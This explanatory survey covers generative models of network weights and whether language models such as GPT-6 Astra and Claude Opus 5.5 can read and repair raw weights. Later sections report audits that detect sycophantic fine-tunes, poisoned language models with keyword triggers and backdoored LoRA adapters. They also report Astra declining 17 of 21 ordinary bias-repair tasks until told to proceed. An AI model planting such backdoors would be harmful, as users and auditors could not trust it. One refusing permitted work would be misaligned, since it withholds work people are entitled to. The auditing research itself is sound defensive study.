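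*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that merging the hypernetwork's internal codes for several documents and then generating one adapter worked better than merging finished adapters. It also found that adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system have a very different structure from fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned adapters for different documents are nearly perpendicular, while generated adapters point in more similar directions and concentrate their effect in fewer of them. An auditing detector trained only on fine-tuned adapters may therefore not work on generated ones.

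Researchers could test composition more directly by describing a task that needs two skills from separate training tasks, such as solving maths problems and answering in French. They could compare the generated adapter with the best single training adapter and with the sum of the two relevant ones. In Program-as-Weights, they could also check whether the mixing coefficients for the combined task resemble those for only one of its parts or a combination of both.

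## Sampling new networks from a learned distribution

A generative model of weights learns from stored networks what working weights look like. It treats these networks as samples from a probability distribution over weight space, estimates that distribution, and draws new sets of weights from the estimate, much as an image generator trained on photographs produces new pictures. A hypernetwork instead computes weights from a description of a task.

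Sampling new networks can only work if trained networks have enough structure in common. Even then, good accuracy in the sampled networks doesn't show that the generator has learned that structure, because it may only be returning stored networks with small changes.

### Decoding new networks from codes

An autoencoder has two parts. An encoder compresses a weight vector W into a shorter code z, and a decoder turns the code back into weights Ŵ. Hyper-representations, which earlier sections used to predict a network's properties, are codes from an autoencoder trained to minimise

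(1 − γ)·‖W − Ŵ‖² + γ·(contrastive loss)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is low when altered copies of the same network get similar codes and different networks get different codes. The coefficient γ sets the balance between the two terms.

To generate networks, the same research group encoded its best stored networks, estimated the distribution of their codes with kernel density estimation, drew new codes and decoded them. Kernel density estimation centres a small probability distribution on each stored code, so drawing a new code amounts to picking a stored one at random and adding noise. With a little noise, the stored codes (2, 1) and (5, 3) might give (2.1, 0.8) and (4.9, 3.2). Unless the noise is large, the new codes will all be close to stored ones.

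The first hyper-representations compressed a whole network at once, which limited them to networks with a few thousand weights. SANE, which Schürholt and colleagues introduced in 2024, cuts the weights into short pieces of equal length, called tokens. For example, in a convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters of size 3 by 3, each filter has 576 weights. If a token holds 230 weights, each filter takes three tokens, the last padded with zeros, so the layer becomes 192 tokens. Each token also carries its position in the network, its layer, and its position within that layer.

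SANE trains on windows of consecutive tokens, so the memory it needs no longer depends on the size of the network. Before training, it uses the weight matching from *Git Re-Basin* to put every network's units in the same order as one reference network's. To generate a network, it encodes a few example networks, draws a new code for each token and decodes the result. The user can generate many candidates, keep the best, and use their codes as the examples for another round.

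Schürholt and colleagues applied SANE to ResNet-18 models with about 12 million weights each, roughly a thousand times as many as models in the zoos previously used with this method. As starting points for further training, the generated networks were 31% more accurate than the baselines on the original task and 28% more accurate after fine-tuning on new ones.

Generated networks usually need this further training. Damian Borth, who leads the group, explains why in *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (The TWIML AI Podcast, 2026). In early experiments, the reconstruction error was very low, but the reconstructed networks barely worked. A decoder can achieve a low squared error by getting typical weights nearly right, yet miss small details that the network depends on. Borth compares the results to the blurry pictures that early image generators produced.

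### Turning noise into weights

A diffusion model is trained to recover a stored weight vector from a copy with random noise added. For example, given (1.5, −1.2, 2.1, 2.6), it might have to return (1, −1, 2, 3), the weights of our four-weight network. To generate a new network, we start with pure noise and let the model remove a little at a time.

Working in small steps avoids the averaging problem we met with hypernetworks. If the training set contains both the four-weight network and its swapped copy, a diffusion model starts near their average, which is not a working network. But as the noise falls, the vector ends up closer to one of the two, and the later steps move it the rest of the way.

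The example also shows why copying is a risk. A model that removed noise perfectly for this training set could produce only the two stored vectors. To produce new ones, it has to fit the training set imperfectly, in a way that happens to generalise well.

Three methods show how researchers have used diffusion:

- **G.pt**, which Peebles and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned from millions of checkpoints, each labelled with its test loss. The user supplies random weights and a target loss, and the model returns weights that should reach the target.
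- **HyperDiffusion**, which Erkoç and colleagues introduced in 2023, learned from neural fields that each store one 3D shape. Every new set of weights therefore produces a shape.
- **P-diff**, which Kai Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses weights with an autoencoder and applies diffusion to the codes. It learned from 300 checkpoints of one image classifier, saved at consecutive steps during an extra epoch after training had converged.

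*Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested these three methods and hyper-representations, each in its main published setting. The table shows how well the generated networks worked. The sizes in the last three rows are the total amount of training data divided by the number of checkpoints.

| Method | Task | Weights generated per network | Stored networks | Generated networks |
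|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-representations | House numbers (SVHN) | about 2,500 | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| G.pt | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | about 7,900 | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| HyperDiffusion | 3D aeroplanes | about 37,000 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| P-diff | CIFAR-100 | about 2,000 | 76.9% | slightly higher |

The HyperDiffusion row gives a distance from real test shapes, so lower is better. In the p-diff experiment, the generator produced only the last two normalisation layers of a ResNet-18, a network with more than 11 million weights. All four generators produced very few weights by current standards, but the diffusion methods nearly matched or exceeded the accuracy of the stored classifiers.

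### Measuring whether a generated network is a copy

Zeng and colleagues first measured the straight-line distance from each generated network to the nearest stored one. For comparison, they measured the distance from each stored network to its nearest stored neighbour. If a generator works as well as training a new network, the two distances should be similar.

Zeng and colleagues adjusted their raw distance comparisons for two of the methods. G.pt had been trained on reordered copies of its checkpoints, so they compared its outputs with every possible reordering of the stored networks. The hyper-representation autoencoder distorts any network passed through it, so they compared its outputs with its reconstructions of the stored networks instead of the originals.

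They also compared behaviour. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of test images that two classifiers get wrong. Their error similarity is

(number of images in both I₁ and I₂) / (number of images in I₁ or I₂ or both)

If one network gets images 1, 2, 3 and 4 wrong and another gets 2, 3, 4 and 5 wrong, they share three of the five errors, so their similarity is 0.6. An exact copy scores 1. The team took each generated network's highest similarity to any stored network, so a low score means its mistakes were unlike those of every stored network. As a simpler check, they counted how often two networks gave the same prediction, right or wrong.

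| Method | Distance, stored to nearest stored | Distance, generated to nearest stored | Same predictions, stored and nearest stored | Same predictions, generated and nearest stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-representations | 50.0 | 8.1 | 75.6% | 98.5% |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 | – | – |
| P-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The evidence of copying is strongest for hyper-representations and HyperDiffusion. Of the networks HyperDiffusion generated, 94.4% were within a distance of 10 of a stored network, while no two stored networks were within 50 of each other. The generated aeroplanes differed visibly from their nearest stored ones only in small details, such as the edges of the wings.

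The case against G.pt is weaker on these two measures. Its networks were closer to the stored ones than separately trained networks were, but by a much smaller margin. The shared predictions are weak evidence, because two classifiers that are each right on 94.5% of images must agree on at least 89% of them.

P-diff's networks were much further from the stored checkpoints than those were from each other, but this is weak evidence that p-diff is the exception, because checkpoints saved one training step apart are bound to be very close. When Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same architecture from scratch, to about the same accuracy, the average distance from one to its nearest neighbour was 44.1, so p-diff's distance of 5.4 is small by comparison.

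### Added noise and averaging

A generator might still be useful if it produced more varied networks than simpler methods could. The simplest method is to add random noise to a stored network's weights. Zeng and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the noisy networks were about as similar to the stored ones as the generated networks were, then compared the performance of the noisy and generated networks.

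For hyper-representations and G.pt, the noisy networks were often at least as accurate as the generated ones. For HyperDiffusion, the noisy and generated shapes were of similar quality and about equally far from the stored shapes. In these three cases, a compute-intensive generator offered no clear advantage over adding random noise.

P-diff beat added noise. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues looked at individual weights and found that the generated values clustered around the average of the stored values. They also found that averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints gave networks with about the same accuracy and error similarity as p-diff's, as did drawing each weight separately from a bell curve fitted to its stored values. As we saw with model soups, averaging related checkpoints often improves accuracy, which would explain how p-diff's networks could be better than the ones it learned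 from.

### Attempts to prevent copying

Image generators also copy their training data when they have little of it. Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary diffusion model on photographs of flowers. With 100 or 500 photographs, the model often reproduced them, sometimes as mirror images, but with 2,749 it produced new flowers. HyperDiffusion also had 2,749 training examples, but it still copied them.

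One possible reason for the copying is that weights vary in more ways than images do. Using a standard estimate based on distances between neighbours, Zeng and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images vary along 12 to 24 dimensions, while the weights of small networks trained on them vary along 62 to 100. The networks have about 12,000 weights each, so this is still consistent with the idea that trained networks occupy a small region of weight space. They say it is unclear whether the higher number of dimensions causes the copying.

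The generators are also large enough to store their training data. HyperDiffusion's has 1.4 billion weights, about 14 times the number of values in its training set. All but 129 of the 2,749 training networks were the closest match to at least one of 20,000 networks it generated. Storing training data could be a privacy problem if someone trained a generator on confidential models.

The usual remedies for copying in image generators did not help. Zeng and colleagues tried shorter training, larger and smaller generators, and two methods for reducing overfitting. Changes that made the generated networks clearly more distant from the ones the generator was trained on also made them worse. For instance, removing layers from G.pt raised the distance from 2.3 to 3.7, about the distance between separately trained networks, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%.

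Another idea is to add reordered copies of the stored networks to the training data, so that the generator learns which differences don't matter. HyperDiffusion no longer produced recognisable shapes when one random reordering was added per network, and its training did not converge when three were added. The hyper-representation autoencoder was trained on reordered copies, but it still reconstructed functionally identical networks differently. When Zeng and colleagues reordered a network's units before encoding it, the reconstruction's accuracy changed by 6 percentage points on average, and the errors of the original and reordered networks' reconstructions had a similarity of only 0.62.

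Zeng and colleagues suggest building permutation symmetry into the generator's architecture, as graph metanetworks do for prediction. SANE instead removes most of the reorderings by aligning the networks before training. Either method should make the distribution easier to learn, because the generator no longer has to treat each reordering as a separate example. But neither rules out copying, since even a generator that respects the symmetry perfectly could still produce nothing but the stored networks, with their units in any order.

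### What should count as a new network

It is reasonable to call a generated network new if it works about as well as the stored networks and differs from each of them in function about as much as separately trained networks differ from each other. It should also be hard to get the same result by adding noise to the stored networks or averaging them.

Suppose the only stored network is our four-weight one, (1, −1, 2, 3), and a generator returns the swapped copy, (−1, 1, 3, 2). As we saw with lineage, the swapped copy is much further from the original than a fine-tuned version is, so it looks more novel by raw distance. But it gives the same output as the original for every input, so by the definition above it isn't new. Reordering its units to match the stored network reduces the distance to zero, which identifies it as a copy without any forward passes.

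Reordering alone would not detect a rescaled copy such as (2, −1, 1, 3), which also computes the same function. Comparing outputs detects both kinds of copy. Comparing weights becomes more informative when the outputs can barely differ, as with digit classifiers that are nearly always right. An extreme example is Ainsworth and colleagues' pair of hand-built classifiers, which give the same labels but check the coordinates in a different order. The second classifier would be useless to someone who wants to combine the predictions of networks that make different mistakes, but someone studying how networks solve a task would consider it new.

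### Generating models for satellite images

Even a new network has limited value if it does the same task as the stored ones. Borth says on The TWIML AI Podcast that if a generator first needs a thousand trained networks, its user gains only one more. His group has therefore tried to generate networks for tasks other than those the stored networks do.

In *GeoSANE* (2026), Hanna, Falk and colleagues trained a version of SANE on 96 public models for analysing satellite and aerial images. The models came from Hugging Face, had many different architectures, and contained about 38 billion weights in total. They trained their autoencoder, which has about 900 million weights, first on a larger collection of general image models and then on the satellite and aerial models.

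To generate a network, they encode an ordinary image model trained on ImageNet (the "prompt"), sample new codes close to its code, and decode them. They generate ten candidates, keep the best three, and fine-tune these on the new task for 50 epochs. The table compares them with other starting points fine-tuned the same way. The scores are accuracy for the first two datasets and standard measures out of 100 for the others.

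| Dataset | Random weights | The prompt itself | Generated, without satellite models | Generated, with satellite models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 (types of scene) | 78.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| Sen12Flood (floods) | 80.4 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| DFC2020 (land-cover maps) | 46.8 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| DIOR (finding objects) | 67.5 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 |

The fourth column is the most useful check, because there the autoencoder had learned only from general image models. Its networks were about as good as the prompt, as we would expect from slightly altered copies, so the extra improvement in the last column must come from the weights of the satellite models. This autoencoder has far fewer weights than its training data contains, so it can't have stored the whole collection the way HyperDiffusion could.

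The generator could still have stored parts of its training collection, which includes Scale-MAE, an existing satellite model with the same architecture as the classifiers that Hanna and colleagues generated. The generated networks might be mixtures of the prompt and models like Scale-MAE. They are probably not plain copies, because they matched or beat Scale-MAE on the five classification datasets with results for both, but the Scale-MAE scores come from other papers and may reflect different fine-tuning. Hanna and colleagues don't report the generated networks' distance from the prompt and Scale-MAE or the overlap in errors, which would help to settle the question.

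Merging pairs of existing satellite models with DARE gave 86.1% on RESISC45, compared with 96.5% for the generated network. But merging is a weak baseline here, because it works best for models fine-tuned from the same base model, and the merged models scored well below the unmerged ones.

On the podcast, Borth says that his group matched a leading satellite model with 350 GPU hours instead of 12,000. *TerraFM* (2025) confirms the larger figure, reporting 200 epochs of training on 64 GPUs, or about 12,000 GPU hours in total. Hanna and colleagues report training the autoencoder for 150 epochs on a single H100 GPU, but they don't give the total time. The 350-hour figure, about two weeks on one GPU, is plausible but comes only from Borth's remark.

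Results on four standard tests support the claim of similar performance. The generated network scored higher than TerraFM on two (74.2 against 73.1, and 65.7 against 64.9) and lower on the other two (97.7 against 98.6, and 98.6 against 99.0).

The comparison of training compute is less fair. The 350 hours can't include training the 96 satellite models, the general image models or the prompt, all of which the method needs. Someone who can download those models for free may reasonably ignore the compute used to train them, but the method doesn't show that such training is unnecessary. TerraFM also took a lot of compute to train, which makes the saving look larger. *RAMEN* (2025) describes another satellite model, trained directly on images in about 800 GPU hours on H100s. Compared with that model, the saving would be a factor of about two instead of 34.

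## Can a language model read raw weights?

Earlier sections covered metanetworks, hypernetworks and weight generators, which are built specifically to work with weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave Astra the weights of other networks and asked it in plain language what those networks do, how to repair them, and what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming.

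### The MIT experiments

The post reports eight experiments, four of them on reading. In some experiments, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in a single reply without tools. In others, it had a Python workspace and sometimes a budget of forward passes. The software developer Matthew Honnibal, cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), objected that the post calls all of these very different set-ups "natively" reading weights. By his count, only three of the eight experiments used raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model used Python.

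Kundu summarises the four reading tests. In one, Astra was given four policies, small networks that choose moves in a game, and named the game each one plays (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway) without a list to choose from. In another, it named the shape that each of three small diffusion models draws (circles, squares or triangles), but it sketched outlines, while the models draw filled shapes.

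The third test used three language models that process text one character at a time, each with 7.2 million weights. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters, and one on English. Takehi and colleagues removed the matrices that convert characters to vectors and back, so Astra could not tell which character was which. Astra still named the right language in both attempts for each model. It also listed exactly the attention heads the team had identified as copying heads. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", a copying head finds the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next.

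In the last test, Astra had to pick out the sycophantic model from two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3, a small chat model with 270 million weights. Given only the weights, it failed in all four attempts. When it was also given attention patterns, which show how much each position in a text draws on the others, it chose correctly for all three pairs.

Takehi and colleagues describe their results as early and released their logs. Kundu notes that most tests had only one to four attempts and says the post gives no grading rules or controls. However, Goworek and colleagues mention one control from the post, in which the MIT team shuffled a network's weights.

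### Reading, guessing and recall

Reading a network's weights means working out what the network does from their values and arrangement. A language model can give the right answer without reading them. It may guess from the layer sizes, since an image classifier with 32 by 32 inputs and ten outputs was probably trained on CIFAR-10. It may recall something published about the task. If it has Python, it may run the network on many inputs and study the outputs.

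Someone who knows only that a network has one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output might guess that it computes the absolute value, a common textbook example. A reader given its weights (1, −1, 2, 3), with the two incoming weights listed first and the two outgoing weights last, can tell that it doubles positive numbers and returns three times the size of negative ones. If we swap the hidden units along with all their weights, giving (−1, 1, 3, 2), this description should stay the same. If we swap only the incoming weights, giving (−1, 1, 2, 3), the network triples positive numbers and returns twice the size of negative ones, so the description should change, but the guess stays the same after either swap.

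Researchers have used several controls of this kind:

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What a real reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same layer sizes for every task | Guessing from layer sizes | Still tell the tasks apart |
| Remove the weights, or shuffle them within each matrix | Guessing from layer sizes or the wording of the question | Lose the right answer |
| Include untrained networks | Naming a task whatever the weights are | Call them untrained |
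| Reorder hidden units along with their weights | Recalling a particular weight file | Give the same answer |
| Reorder the output classes | Recalling the usual order of the classes | Match the names to the new order |
| Train networks on invented tasks | Recalling a published task | Describe the task correctly |
| Forbid tools, or check all the code | Running the network | Still give the right answer |

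Passing one control doesn't show that a model can read weights. A model that always answers "Pong" passes the test with reordered hidden units because its answer never changes. Removing the weights doesn't show why a model fails, so *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) adds a version of the question that replaces the weights with the name of the right shape. A model that still chooses the wrong option has trouble with the instructions or the answer format, so its failure on the original question is only weak evidence that it can't read weights.

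### A replication with rules fixed in advance

Kundu repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using newly trained networks for all the reading tests. The grading rules for each experiment were written before it began. Kundu also included untrained networks and reordered copies, and checked Claude's code for forbidden forward passes.

| Reading test | Astra, MIT post | Claude Opus 5.5, Kundu |
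|---|---|---|
| Game | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Shape | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Training language | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Copying heads | exact list for all 3 models | strongest head named in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Sycophantic model, from weights alone | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Sycophantic model, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |

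The two columns don't show which model reads better, because the networks and prompts were different.

For the games, Kundu trained policies on the Atari versions of Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway. Each policy takes the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input and chooses among 18 actions, so layer sizes don't show which game it plays. Claude received all 13,586 weights as text, with no tools. It identified the game in every attempt on Pong and Freeway, in four of five on Breakout, and in none on Ms. Pac-Man.

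Claude looked at which actions the output layer favours and which few bytes have unusually large weights. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, it noticed that every upward action had a positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it compared the important bytes with published maps of Atari memory that it remembered. Claude could find those bytes by reading the weights, but it had to recall from the maps that byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but didn't remember a map that fitted them.

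Layer sizes misled Claude in an additional test on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Kundu padded every network with unused inputs and outputs so that each had eight inputs and four outputs. Those are the normal sizes for one of the tasks, LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu instead used ten inputs and five outputs, Claude named another benchmark with exactly those sizes in 21 of 28 attempts. Only the other seven answers mentioned padding or unused inputs, and all seven were correct.

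Claude recognised all ten untrained control networks across Kundu's tests, often from the range of their starting weights. This shows that it looked at the numbers, but not that it could identify a trained network's task from its weights. It still guessed LunarLander for most of the trained networks.

On the diffusion models, Claude identified squares and triangles in four of five attempts each. But it described every circle model as drawing handwritten digits, apparently a guess based on the model being a small greyscale image generator. One of these answers counted as correct under Kundu's rules only because it mentioned a ring.

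The character models show the clearest difference between reading and guessing. Claude could analyse the weights in Python but could not run any part of the network. In all 15 attempts, it named the head with the highest copying score, which Kundu had measured by running the complete model. Every head it named also scored higher than every head it left out. Claude used a standard interpretability method, multiplying the matrices inside each head and looking for heads in different layers that work together.

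Yet Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, with only 30% to 40% confidence. It had found a useful clue in the weights, estimating that the Python model relied mainly on about 75 to 100 characters and the other two models on 26 to 38. But it took every estimate as a sign of English and never considered romanised Japanese. The five correct answers in the table are therefore guesses that happened to fit the English model.

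In the Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suggests that Astra probably gained its abilities from training on earlier experiments in which people did similar work. Even if Claude learned the method that way, it had to apply it to networks that Kundu had just trained rather than recall the answers, and it found a different copying head in each network.

### Reading the first layer

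Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the game and shape tests on the MIT team's own networks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Astra named the right shape in all nine attempts and Claude in eight. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

The same control showed that some models relied on guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was right in 11 of 28 attempts on intact networks and 4 of 14 on shuffled ones. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, typically with 80% confidence. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 correctly.

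Even when the answer depends on the weights, the game networks are unusually easy to read. Each input is one cell of a 10 by 10 grid in one channel, and the prompt lists which channels show the player, moving objects, rewards or obstacles. Goworek and colleagues cite Sean Goedecke, who used a few lines of code to plot the size of the weights leaving each cell as a heatmap. If nothing ever appears in a cell during training, its weights receive no gradient and stay small, so the heatmap shows where each type of object appeared. Breakout's paddle forms a row at the bottom, and Pac-Man's corridors form a maze. A person can often recognise the game without looking at any later layer.

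To test whether Astra could read more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. The first was Whac-A-Mole. In the second, the player is an asteroid that must dodge bullets and hit the spaceship firing them. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to shoot at targets above and below.

Astra recovered the layout in every attempt and named Whac-A-Mole all three times. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. This is good evidence that Astra read the weights, because an answer based on memory of the game would have included all nine.

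But Astra mostly missed the rules. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to hit them with the "do nothing" action. It never inferred that the spaceship fires the bullets, and it called the asteroid game Frogger in all three attempts. In one of three attempts on the shooting game, it correctly inferred that "up" and "down" must fire, because the player never leaves the middle row but both actions have strong weights. That inference went beyond the layout, and Astra gave it 64% confidence.

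### Familiar datasets

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested Claude Opus 5.5 with less help. Claude had no tools and received every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. The prompts described the inputs only as red, green and blue channels and didn't name the dataset or its classes.

Claude did simple calculations well. The networks store a running variance that starts at 1 and by default keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. If the new values are small, the running variance falls to about 0.9³, or 0.73, after three steps. Claude correctly inferred from running variances near 0.73 that a network had trained for only about three steps.

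Claude's descriptions of the images were less reliable. CIFAR-10 has a standard class order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Claude found these two groups in the output weights and named the dataset with 90% confidence. In the label-permutation control, the vehicles moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the network's accuracy did not change. Claude found the groups at their new positions but still used the standard order to name the classes. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got every one wrong. For example, it read the outputs for cars and lorries as deer and horses.

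This result shows that Claude read the grouping from the weights but recalled the names, which a correct answer would not have revealed. In another control, the values within each weight array were shuffled, and the network's accuracy was only 7.8%. Claude noticed that the groups were missing but still guessed CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence.

The same habit led to errors on less familiar data. Claude named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and MNIST for two trained on handwritten Japanese characters. It also decided that a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy recognised animals. In that network, a feature that responds to green areas favours the output for trees, which Claude labelled "frog".

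The paper concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with expectations about famous datasets, and finds no evidence that it follows signals through the middle layers. Claude often said that it had examined only a few of the middle units. But most tests were run only once, and none required Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input. Tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be impossible in one reply. Layer sizes don't fully explain Claude's answers, because it described the CIFAR-10 network as using colour photographs and the Japanese one as using greyscale strokes, even though the sizes and wording were the same.

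### Network size and calculation

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, measured how a language model's reading of weights changes with network size. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship between the risk of death and made-up laboratory values, so medical knowledge could not reveal it. In some, the risk rose once one value passed a threshold, and in others it rose only when two values were both high (an interaction).

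Astra had to write a simple formula that behaved like the network. A relationship counted as recovered if it had the right direction in the formula and at least half its strength in the network. Without tools, Astra gave these results:

| Weights | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| 1,217 | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs |

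Astra also recovered half-strength versions of both relationships in every run at 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, the quality of its formulas varied widely between runs. In the runs that failed, Astra wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned. It had instead calculated the network's slopes for one typical patient and assumed they applied everywhere, which misses an interaction that appears only at high values.

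Liu and Yang also reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights of half the units. Reversing both leaves the output unchanged because the networks use tanh, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Astra found the same relationships with almost the same strengths, even though every weight had changed. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, reports similar success on a 253-weight network that steers a tractor, with a prompt that explained the inputs and outputs.

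These limits are consistent with Astra's success on game policies with about 17,000 weights, because naming a familiar game can require little more than the layout in the first layer, while describing an interaction requires combining the effects of many units. The network's structure also matters. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate a 20,486-weight Breakout network into Python. Astra had written this network itself, and only 815 of its weights were nonzero. Both models could analyse the weights with code but not run the network, and both produced programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

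Liu and Yang then gave Astra a Python calculator. One version contained the weights, while the other only returned the network's predictions for inputs that Astra chose. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. Twelve of those runs used only predictions, and their formulas were about as accurate as those made with the weights.

For these networks, Astra therefore gained nothing from seeing the weights once it could experiment. This comparison tests whether access to the weights helps, which banning tools alone can't do. However, the networks had only 20 inputs, and ordinary input values were enough to reveal what the networks did, so the result may not carry over to a backdoor whose trigger nobody would think to try.

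The instructions also affected the results. With the default instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a bias, usually because the question did not define what counted as biased. When Liu and Yang told it to choose a reasonable definition and continue, it attempted all 24. Refusals in a reading test can therefore hide a model's ability.

### Picking out a misbehaving model

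Kundu's sycophancy test comes closer to a practical audit. The two Gemma models in each pair were trained on the same questions, in which the user suggests an answer but sounds unsure. One model was trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude received the weights of both models, the vocabulary, and the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors and, in this model, back again. It then had to choose the sycophantic model.

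The embedding let Claude calculate how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3" from the input to the output. Several late heads copied labels much more strongly in one model of each pair than in the other, and Claude correctly identified that model as sycophantic. Astra may have failed in the MIT test because it lacked some of this information, but it is unclear from the post exactly what Astra received.

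Six correct answers out of six are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only three pairs and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. The task also suited the method, since half of the multiple-choice questions used the labels A to D and the sycophantic model only had to copy a label. The heads Claude named from the weights failed Kundu's test of whether they paid much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model, while the heads it named with the help of attention patterns passed in all six attempts.

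Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could identify a poisoned language model with 190 million weights without using code. The poisoned models produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The researchers gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as plain text and told it that one was poisoned. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from later fine-tuning. The second result could easily be chance.

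In the easier case, Astra found that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in only one of the models. It labelled these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish that model had learned to produce. In the harder case, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

Astra also compared pairs of LoRA adapters, one harmless and one trained to lie or run scams, and picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra was right in 13 of 32 runs at a lower reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, about the same as guessing. It did not identify the trigger or the behaviour in any of those 64 runs.

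## Language models that repair and write weights

Before language models could devise edits themselves, researchers edited weights with fixed algorithms. A well-known one, ROME (Meng et al., 2022), changes a single fact in a language model. For example, it can make a model answer "Paris" when asked which city the Space Needle is in.

### A formula for changing one fact

ROME edits one matrix W in a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position in a text separately. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the activation vector that reaches the matrix when the model reads the subject's name, and the value W·k is what the matrix adds to the residual stream. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a new value v* that makes the model give the desired answer. It then computes the new matrix directly:

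W_new = W + (v* − W·k)·uᵀ / (uᵀ·k), where u = C⁻¹·k

C is the average of each key times its own transpose, over many ordinary keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k cancels the factor uᵀ·k and gives exactly v*. The added term has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter.

Suppose W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so ordinary keys mostly lie along the first coordinate. We want the key (1, 1) to return (1, 6). Then u = (0.25, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 5). It returns (1, 6) for our key, but it also changes the output for the common key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Ignoring C and using u = k would have changed that output more, to (1, 2.5). Among all the matrices that return v* for k, ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least.

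The person using ROME has to choose which fact and which layer to edit, whereas in weight-space programming a language model decides what to measure, which weights to change and by how much.

### Repairing a model that repeated itself

The MIT team's most widely reported result was a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model often repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 32,768-token limit. The team gave Astra the weights and a budget of 50 runs on practice maths problems. According to Kundu's summary, Astra traced the repetition to one direction that feed-forward layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of each layer's output matrix, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

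Kundu repeated the experiment on the same model with Claude Opus 5.5, giving it 10, 25 or 50 runs of 64 practice problems each. The table shows both sets of results. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| | Before, MIT | After Astra's edit | Before, Kundu | After Claude's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% | 6.7% | 51.4–58.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
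| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% | 22.2% | 54.2% |
| Answers that hit the token limit, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 33.1% | – | – |

Claude got similar scores by changing the model's output rather than the internal direction. It made "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning marker more or less likely, and it rescaled the final normalisation step. This rescaling has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

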